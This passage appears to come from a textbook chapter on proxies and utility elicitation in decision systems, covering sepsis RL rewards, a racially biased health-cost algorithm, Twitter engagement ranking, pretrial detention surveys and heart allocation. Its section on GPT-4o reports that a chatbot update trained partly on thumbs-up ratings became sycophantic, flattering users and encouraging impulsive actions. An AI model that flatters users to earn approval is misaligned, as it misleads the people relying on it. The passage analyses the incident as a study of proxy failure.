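The experimental results look better than a hospital could expect. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, mainly controlling how pessimistic the algorithm was, and kept the one that performed best on the real task. Even the policies trained on wrong rewards therefore benefited slightly from the right one. A hospital could choose settings this way only by testing policies on patients.

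Later researchers have used the finding to check their data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first trains policies on the same three wrong rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable for comparing reward-learning methods if those policies still perform well.

Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, tested a program that would learn insulin doses from patients with diabetes marking stretches of their own records as good or bad. The tests used three simulated patients and simulated marks. Depending on the marks, the program matched the average blood glucose of a standard controller set to targets from 100 to 200 mg/dL, so the reward mattered. The program still performed well when some marks were wrong. Unlike the robots, it was penalized for departing from a policy trained on an established measure of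 risk. This penalty protects patients from bad marks only because researchers had already chosen a sensible reward for the underlying policy.

### When the reward matters in intensive care

Hospital records have some positive bias, because trained doctors rarely give absurd doses. A pessimistic algorithm will avoid such doses whatever reward it is trained with. Li and colleagues mention health care as a field where this bias is likely.

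But hospital records also contain deaths. To get their results with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the hopper and walker robots' falls from the data, since otherwise a robot could stay within the data by falling. In Tan and colleagues' Boston data, 15 percent of the patients died. A reward of zero would not discourage a policy from repeating the treatment that preceded those deaths. Deleting the records of patients who died wouldn't solve the problem, because the survivors were less sick to begin with and their doses may be too low for anyone in severe shock.

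A long record does not mean success either, since the patients who died had a median stay of 97 hours in intensive care, compared with 58 for survivors. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem, for robots that have to reach a goal, by treating success as a state that lasts forever. A hospital could do the same for patients who go home, but it would first have to decide which outcomes are good, and that amounts to adding a reward for survival.

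The choice of reward probably matters more for some patients than for others. When nearly all doctors give a similar low dose, a pessimistic policy will recommend something close to it under almost any reward. In septic shock, where doctors disagree about fluids and vasopressors, the records contain several combinations, and which one the policy recommends depends on the reward. Hidden confounding is also most worrying for these patients.

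A hospital could check how much the reward affects the policy by training on zero, random and reversed rewards and comparing the recommended doses. If the doses barely change, the policy is mostly copying past practice, and debating the weight on lactate would be pointless. Doctors should examine the reward for any patients whose recommended doses change a lot.

The data can also prevent a good reward from producing a good policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when valuable actions are rare in the records, pessimism leads to a policy that avoids them, much as the safe methods for bail kept the existing rule. If doctors have seldom given vasopressors early to a group of patients who would benefit, the learned policy may not give them early either, even with a perfect reward. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in the records are hard to correct for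 the same reason. The usual remedy is to collect more varied records, but a policy learned from such records depends more heavily on the reward.

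## Deployed systems that optimized a stand-in for their goal

Sepsis researchers often reward a fall in lactate as a stand-in for recovery. Organizations that run large automated systems have also used proxies because their goals were harder to measure. US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicted spending, Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, and OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

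Like policy learning from records, each of these systems needs a utility function, but they don't always estimate causal effects from those records. The health algorithm predicts what a patient will cost, not how much the extra care would help. Twitter's algorithm predicted what users would do with a post, and the company also ran randomized experiments. A chatbot in training writes new answers and gets scores for them, so it isn't limited to old ones.

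### How a proxy changes who is chosen

Suppose a clinic can send a nurse to two of its five patients and wants to help those with the largest number of chronic conditions. Each condition usually leads to $2,000 of care a year, but some patients get more or less than that for reasons unrelated to their health.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Usual spending | Difference from usual | Actual spending |
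|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12,000 | −5,000 | 7,000 |
| B | 5 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| C | 4 | 8,000 | +1,000 | 9,000 |
| D | 3 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| E | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Patients A and B are the sickest, but a clinic that ranks patients by spending will choose B and C, because A lives far from the hospital and seldom goes. Even a perfect forecast of spending would rank A third. If the clinic's model had been overestimating A's spending, adding travel distance would make the forecast more accurate and could push A down the list.

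In general, a proxy $P$ is the goal $G$ plus a deviation $D$, which covers everything else that moves the proxy:

$$P = G + D$$

If $D$ is the same for everyone, ranking by $P$ gives the same order as ranking by $G$. If $D$ varies, the cases ranked highest by $P$ tend to have a high $D$ as well as a high $G$.

This may do little damage on average. If $G$ and $D$ are independent and normally distributed, choosing by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal achieves 90 percent of the improvement that choosing by the goal itself would. The damage is greater when $D$ is systematically lower for some people, especially when places are scarce. Suppose two groups have equal needs, but the proxy runs half a standard deviation lower in the second. A cutoff that admits half of the first group admits 31 percent of the second. A cutoff that admits 3 percent of the first group admits only 0.9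 percent of the second, less than a third of the first group's rate.

### Health spending in place of health need

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm had given patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results.

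The health systems wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, so the task became predicting need rather than estimating treatment effects. The algorithm's developers then used total medical spending in the following year to represent need. The hospital study examines only this use of spending. The assumption that the neediest patients benefit most is also open to doubt, since the most deprived households in the Kenyan cash-transfer trial gained less than average.

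The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse results than white patients on tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

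Several common checks for bias would have missed this. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Black patients were also overrepresented among those automatically identified, making up 18 percent of that group compared with 12 percent of the whole sample. But Black patients were sicker, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

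The result arose because spending differed from need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had more emergency visits and dialysis, but less surgery and specialist care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include transport problems, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the effects of these factors.

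To measure the effect on enrollment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the patients' actual health that year, which no algorithm would know in advance, so the widely quoted 46.5 percent is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

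In a second, more informative experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest. One target was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
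|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models find expensive and unhealthy patients about equally well, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Someone comparing the models only on how well they predict could easily pick any of them.

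Total spending looks like a poor target even for an insurer that cares only about money. Care-management programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 15 percent more of those costs than the one trained on total costs, and its top group included 50 percent more Black patients. By targeting avoidable costs, the developers could therefore have served the insurer's goal better and also reduced the disparity. Switching the target from avoidable costs to chronic conditions does involve a trade-off, because the model then finds more illness but captures fewer avoidable costs.

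### Doctors' decisions and an attempted repair

Optum, which sells the algorithm, confirmed the result on its own data but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading." In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that the cost model was one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's records allow a partial test of that reply. Doctors and administrators enrolled patients in 1.3 percent of the yearly records, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 percent. So human judgment did little to correct the score in this hospital. The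 doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall, since a patient's clinic and insurance also affected who could join.

Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

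That is strong evidence that the target was responsible. It is weaker evidence about patients' health, because the new score includes a prediction of health and was tested on how well it matched health. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes and so look healthier than they are under both the old and new targets. Blood tests can detect it only in patients who come in to have them.

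It is unclear how far the industry has changed. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product as Impact Pro and reported that Optum was working with the researchers to fix it. New York State officials asked Optum's owner, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties organization. But more than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He added that developers often presented cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs," and argued that they should have to state what their products predict.

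Federal regulators have since prohibited discrimination through such tools, but their rule is not well suited to finding this fault. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* requires health organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so the requirement would probably cover it. But the fault came from predicting cost, and a hospital that checked only the inputs could miss its effect. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gave a compliance deadline of May 1, 2025, and warned that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear.

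Checking a prediction target for bias may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and reports that a method called AEquity could pick the least biased target from small samples. The test used 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available. The method can only find a better target if the hospital has already recorded one.

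None of this work shows how many patients became sicker because a spending forecast kept them out of the program. That would require knowing what the program would have done for them. Obermeyer (2025) says in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* that records are enough to check whether an algorithm predicts accurately, but finding out how a tool affects patients' health takes a randomized trial.

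### Engagement in place of what users want

Twitter, now called X, recorded what users did with posts but not whether the posts were worth their time. In April 2023, its ranking algorithm relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, sharing, watching a video or staying on a post for at least two minutes. A reply counted as engagement whether the user wrote it out of interest or anger.

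Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with the most recent posts from accounts the user follows. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm chose for each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts at the same time. The user then rated all of them in random order.

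The researchers, unlike a hospital comparing two treatments, could see which posts each ranking would have shown each user. The two sets of posts therefore can't differ because of who the users are or whom they follow.

The table shows how much the algorithm's choices differ from the most recent posts, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's choices have more of the quality. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

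| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
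| Wanting to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

Before the study, Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's choices would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the choice of utility function. Across all posts, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a somewhat useful proxy for what they wanted. It failed for political posts, probably because people reply to posts that anger them even when they would rather not see them. A company that looked only at the overall average would miss this failure.

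Whether this counts as a failure for Twitter depends on the company's goal. In Twitter's experiments, people spent more time on the platform when posts were ranked by engagement than when the most recent posts came first. If the company wanted people to spend more time there, engagement was a good stand-in, and the conflict was between the company's utility and its users' utility, as with the bank and its loan applicants.

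The audit covers a single moment, so it measures only part of the algorithm's effect. Writers may have learned to post angrier material because the algorithm promotes it, and users may have followed accounts that it showed them. Either change would make the recent posts angrier too, so the comparison would understate the algorithm's total effect. Lasting effects on political attitudes might also be smaller than the ratings suggest. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they rated 20 posts one by one, which isn't how people normally read them.

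### Ranking by what users say they want

An alternative is to ask users which posts they want and rank by the answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 posts that each user had rated. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent. The researchers built the new timeline from the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random.

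Posts in the new timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than posts in the engagement ranking. They were also less partisan and contained less hostility between political groups. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the side opposing the reader's. Posts attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while posts attacking the other side remained about as common. The two rankings did not differ significantly in their effect on readers' opinions of either side.

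Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, at least for anyone who wants people to hear from their opponents or think less badly of them. Each user can get the timeline they asked for while hostility between the groups stays the same. If the goal includes effects on other people, adding up what individual users want to see will omit part of it.

Milli and colleagues made a small change to the tie-breaking so that, among posts with equal scores, those without hostility toward the other side came first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. Because users had only three possible answers, there were many ties, and the change could work without overriding anyone's stated preference. With finer ratings there would be fewer ties, and the designers would have to decide how far to depart from users' preferences to reduce hostility.

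The simulation also had few posts to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool and might find civil posts from the other side that users would gladly read. But it would have less information about what users want, because most people rarely answer surveys or use controls such as a "do not recommend" button. It would have to predict most users' answers, and the people who do respond may not be typical.

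### Thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot's training

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

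That first account blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. During this stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

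Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but several changes can together reverse a preference that none would reverse alone. Suppose the original training favors a candid answer over a flattering one by 6 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 2.5 points. The candid answer still wins by 1 point with any two changes, but the flattering answer wins by 1.5 with all three. Testing one change at a time would not reveal the reversal.

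OpenAI's final checks were unlikely to catch the problem. It gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Those users seemed to like it. But if people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. A similar problem arose when researchers scored the sepsis policies with the same rewards used to train them. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

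Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence that the update as a whole changed the model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal did. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company could train two versions that differed only in that signal and compare their answers to the same prompts. OpenAI didn't report such a comparison in either account, and outsiders couldn't run one because they had neither the training system nor the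 ratings.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. This should help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks. It would help less with a user who enjoys the praise for months, or who makes a bad decision with the chatbot's encouragement and never blames it. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to holding back a model over its behavior even when users rate it well. Those checks don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer, but OpenAI first has to decide how much agreeableness is too much.

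## Surveys and experiments that ask people what each error costs

Clicks, bills and thumbs-up ratings record what people did, so an analyst has to guess what they value. The analyst can instead use a survey to ask people which of two harms they would rather suffer, how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case, or which of two complete sets of results they prefer. Getting numbers for a utility function from such answers is called elicitation. Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others.

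### A day in jail or a burglary

In the United States, a judge may jail someone before trial if the public's interest in safety outweighs that person's interest in liberty. The law doesn't specify how to weigh the two. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to find out with an online survey. Their method, relative harm valuation, asks people to imagine being jailed and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two harms. Economists more often ask how much people would pay to avoid a harm, but the answers depend on how rich the respondents are.

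Stevenson describes the survey procedure in UVA Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose the month in jail, they next chose between a year in jail and the burglary. After a few choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They answered the same questions about robbery and serious assault.

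The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an aggravated assault with a month. To turn these answers into a detention threshold, suppose a crime is as bad as $K$ days in jail, and a person has a chance $p$ of committing it during a detention of $d$ days. Detention prevents at least as much harm as it causes when

$$p \ge \frac{d}{K}$$

| Length of detention | Risk of serious assault needed | Risk of robbery needed | Risk of burglary needed |
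|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 days | 10% | 100% | Never enough |
| 2 weeks | 47% | Never enough | Never enough |
| 30 days | 100% | Never enough | Never enough |

Stevenson and Mayson make a similar calculation in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, where a two-week detention is justified only by a 50 percent risk of serious assault. These thresholds assume that every day in jail is equally bad. If the worst harm comes early, for instance because people lose their jobs, justifying a short detention would take a higher risk than the table shows.

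Actual risks are far below these thresholds. In studies of one widely used risk tool, people in the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month. A county would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offense. By the median answers, that would do as much harm as 40 serious assaults. The benefit would equal the harm only for someone who thinks a serious assault is as bad as 40 months in jail. Rearrests undercount crimes, but even if only one violent offense in four led to a rearrest, the harm by the median answers would still be 10 times the benefit.

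The survey could also help with the Dane County risk tool, where the best threshold depended on how many flags are as bad as one violent crime. Suppose a violent crime is as bad as 30 days in jail. If a flag adds 5 days in jail on average, a violent crime is as bad as 6 flags, and the re-analysis supports raising the threshold. If a flag adds only one day, a violent crime is as bad as 30 flags, and the best threshold depends on how cautiously the county extrapolates from its data. The county would therefore also need to estimate from data how much jail time a flag adds.

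### Objections to the jail survey

People may be bad at imagining what jail is like. Nearly a third of the respondents said that they or someone close to them had been in jail, and another third said that they or someone close to them had been a crime victim. Both groups gave almost the same median answers as the whole sample. This is reassuring, although respondents who only know someone who went to jail may not know much about what it was like.

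A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. If nine people in ten equated a serious assault with a month in jail and the tenth equated it with 40 years, the median would be a month but the mean would be about 49 months, enough to justify detaining the highest-risk group. Stevenson says there was a lot of agreement about how bad jail is, and that almost nobody would spend more than a year there to avoid a burglary. But a year is 365 times the median answer for burglary, so people could still have disagreed widely.

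The survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence, which are among the crimes judges fear most. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* explains that almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so asking about it would tell researchers little. An analyst could still assume that a murder is as bad as 40 years in jail and every other violent offense is as bad as one month. Detaining the highest-risk group would then break even if about 1 in 12 of their violent offenses were murders. The real share is surely much lower, so counting the omitted crimes probably wouldn't justify detaining this group as a whole, though it could matter for a defendant who has threatened to kill someone.

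The estimates also leave out indirect harms, such as the harm to children when a parent is jailed and the fear that crime causes among neighbors. Stevenson and Mayson expect such harms on both sides and doubt that including them would change the main result. The indirect harms would have to be far larger for crime than for jail to overturn a ratio of 40 to 1.

The hardest objection is about whose harm counts. Stevenson and Mayson count harm to detainees in full, because the law presumes them innocent and forbids punishment before trial. They asked respondents to imagine themselves in jail because people might assume that a stranger facing jail had done something wrong, and care less about him. But many people would defend counting a detainee's suffering for less, and Stevenson and Mayson concede that counting it in full can seem unjust when someone has credibly accused the detainee of threatening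 them. The disagreement is in effect about what welfare weight to give detainees. At a 2.5 percent risk, detention breaks even only if harm to a detainee counts for 1/40 as much as the same harm to a victim. That discount is probably much larger than most people who favor one would accept if they saw the number.

Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently used the same method to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm that crimes cause. Their initial results suggest that sentences for some crimes are routinely disproportionate. The two pairs of researchers compare their findings in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender. The surveys asked about different punishments for different purposes, so the findings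 don't necessarily conflict. Still, a county that plans to use such results should check whether its own residents give similar answers.

### Unneeded operations per cancer found

In medicine, a survey can ask about the decision directly, such as how many unneeded operations doctors or patients would accept to find one more cancer. If the answer is $N$, finding a cancer is worth $N$ unneeded operations, and the threshold formula gives a decision threshold of $1/(1+N)$. An answer of 9 means operating when the risk of cancer is 10 percent or more.

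The same answer can be used to score a model. Net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the number of unneeded operations, with each operation counted as $1/N$ of a cancer:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{FP}{n}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives among $n$ patients. For the ovarian tumor results from Wynants and colleagues, the formula gives the following figures per 1,000 women.

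| Policy | Cancers found | Unneeded operations | Net benefit if *N* = 16 | Net benefit if *N* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 410 | 590 | 373 | 115 |
| Operate at 6% risk | 402 | 230 | 388 | 287 |
| Operate at 31% risk | 361 | 89 | 355 | 317 |
| Operate at 50% risk | 312 | 59 | 308 | 283 |

At $N = 16$, using the model with a 6 percent threshold instead of operating on everyone is worth as much as finding 15 more cancers per 1,000 women. The best threshold at $N = 2$ is 31 percent.

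A rough answer is enough for a clinic to choose between these policies. Moving from a 31 percent threshold to a 6 percent one finds 41 more cancers but leads to 141 more unneeded operations, or about 3.4 for each additional cancer found. Operating on everyone finds only 8 more cancers, with 45 unneeded operations for each. Anyone who would accept between 3.4 and 45 unneeded operations to find one more cancer should therefore choose the 6 percent threshold. If doctors in a survey gave answers from 5 to 30, they would all favor that threshold despite disagreeing widely about the value of finding a cancer.

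However, a doctor may easily misread the question as being about all the patients together, when it is about the last few the clinic would operate on. With a 6 percent threshold, the clinic performs 230 unneeded operations and finds 402 cancers, or about 0.6 unneeded operations per cancer. A doctor who says "no more than one" with that overall ratio in mind would be happy with this policy, but an analyst who puts $N = 1$ into the formula would set the threshold at 50 percent and miss 90 more cancers.

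The question also mixes facts with values, because a doctor has to guess how often a missed tumor kills and how often surgery causes complications. Estimating those rates separately, as Wynants and colleagues did, makes it easier to correct a factual mistake without asking everyone again.

### Choosing between two diagnostic systems

In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) asked ten people how many times worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. None could answer with full confidence. They agreed that it was easier to compare the results of two diagnostic systems, which is what people do in Hiranandani's method, metric elicitation.

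The method works with confusion matrices, which are tables of how many true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives a system produces. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the correct decisions,

$$U = w\,TP + (1-w)\,TN$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are shares of all patients. Every additional cancer caught is one fewer missed, so this person considers a missed cancer $w/(1-w)$ times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold for a calibrated model is $1-w$. The method then finds $w$ by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values:

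1. Train a model and record the confusion matrix at each possible threshold. Hiranandani used 699 breast tumor records, of which about 35 percent were malignant, and tried 10,001 thresholds. He then smoothed the results to remove small bumps due to the limited data.
2. Pick several values of $w$ spread across the range that is still possible. For each one, find the confusion matrix that would be best for someone with that value.
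3. Ask the person to choose between pairs of these matrices. A person's utility rises as the threshold approaches their ideal and falls beyond it, so a few choices reveal which half of the range contains their $w$.
4. Discard the other half and repeat until the range is no more than 0.05 wide.

Five rounds of at most three questions each are enough to narrow a range from 0 to 1, so the search takes at most 15 questions.

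Suppose 100 patients are screened, and system A misses 4 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while system B misses 2 and raises 24. Someone who prefers B accepts 14 more false alarms to catch 2 more cancers, so for them a missed cancer is at least 7 times as bad as a false alarm. In the next pair of systems, catching each additional cancer might require 15 more false alarms, to test whether their ratio is above 15 as well.

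The ten participants were 25 to 28 years old and had some experience with machine learning or biomedical research. They first answered questions to check that they understood the charts, then made the choices that determined their weights. The weights imply the following cost ratios.

| Participants | Missed cancer : false alarm | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 12.5% |
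| 3 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 36% |

If they felt the same way about ovarian surgery, the first eight would choose the 6 percent threshold from the previous example, and the other two would choose the 31 percent threshold.

To test the weights, Hiranandani gave each participant 15 more randomly chosen pairs. The weights predicted 91 percent of the choices on average. The figure was 73 percent for one participant and at least 87 percent for all the others. He points out that the study had no baseline for judging these figures. A useful baseline would be a rule that always picks the system that misses fewer cancers. Most participants said they chose this way, so the rule might predict many of their choices without any elicited weights.

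The search is also imprecise for people who care much more about missed cancers than false alarms, because a stopping range of 0.05 covers very different views near the end of the scale. For example, a ratio of 31 corresponds to a weight of about 0.03 on true negatives, and changing that weight by 0.02 either way gives a ratio of 19 or 90.

The study had several practical lessons:

- **Numbers:** With results per 100 patients, rounding sometimes made two systems look identical or made one obviously better. Hiranandani recommends showing results per 10,000 patients or more.
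- **Charts:** Participants saw a flow chart and a bar chart of each system's results, but soon looked only at the flow chart. Some looked only at the two kinds of error, so a simpler display might work better.
- **Close choices:** People took longer when two systems were similar, and probably made more mistakes. Later questions in a binary search compare increasingly similar systems, so the final halvings are the least reliable.
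- **Consequences:** Participants wanted to know the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and how much a false alarm would cost a patient financially and emotionally.

The last lesson suggests that the ratios depend partly on what participants assumed about cancer treatment. A doctor who shares the participants' values but knows how well late-stage cancer responds to treatment might give a different ratio.

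### Allocating donor hearts

A policy for allocating donor hearts must balance more than two kinds of result. Officials reviewing US organ allocation have surveyed people about patient characteristics, such as whether blood type or distance from the donor should matter more when ranking candidates. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may favor the most urgent patients in order to save lives, although some of those patients will die soon after a transplant. The researchers therefore asked people about the results of the whole system and used a computer to work out which patients to prioritize.

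The table shows one of their questions and the average weight that participants gave each outcome. The weights add up to 1.

| Outcome | Option A | Option B | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
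| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Miles traveled per heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call." Someone with the average weights would choose B, mainly because of its higher survival on the waiting list.

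Each weight applies to an outcome rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so its meaning depends on the outcome's original range. An example in the study implies that this range is about 17 years for life-years and 50 percentage points for waiting-list survival. With those ranges, the average weights make one more year of life per heart worth about as much as 4 more percentage points of waiting-list survival. Most people would find that trade-off easier to judge than a choice between weights of 0.37 and 0.28.

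With six outcomes, a simple binary search is no longer enough, so the program keeps track of every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far. It picks one near the middle and creates two options that would be equally good under those weights but differ where the weights are most uncertain. Either choice rules out many of the remaining sets.

If the weights are still not precise enough after up to 30 such questions, the program checks a list of millions of possible weightings. It asks the person to compare a small sample of options, ranks the options, and deletes every weighting that the ranking rules out. It repeats this until it can pick one weighting. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, if the person's answers are consistent, the result is within a chosen margin of their true weights. In simulations with inconsistent answers, the method had 30 percent less error than a rival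 method that needed about as many questions.

The method assumes that each outcome contributes to utility separately and in proportion to its size. Without an assumption like this, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But the assumption means that an extra year of life counts the same whether hearts already add 5 years or 15. It also rules out firm limits, such as rejecting any policy that gives disadvantaged patients less than a certain share of the hearts.

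The 26 people who finished the survey came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. They needed about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 people quit after about 8 questions on average, and the analysis excluded them. The weights therefore come from a small group of unusually educated and persistent people, and there is no reason to expect people waiting for a heart transplant to share them.

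Each participant then answered 10 more questions, and the weights predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent excluding "too close to call" answers. Most errors involved options that the weights scored as nearly equal. Accuracy rose to 91 percent when predictions also counted as correct if the two scores were within 0.1 of each other.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict answers better than the weights by reading participants' explanations of their choices. For the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the weights predicted 82 percent of answers and the best language model method predicted 79 percent. The difference is 4 answers out of 130, too small to show that the weights are better, but the explanations didn't help much.

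### What the survey changed about who gets a heart

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximize utility under the average weights. They tested it in a simulator based on US transplant records from April to December 2019. The table compares the learned policy with the current rules, with a policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible with knowledge of the future.

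| | Current rules | Most life-years | Survey weights | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
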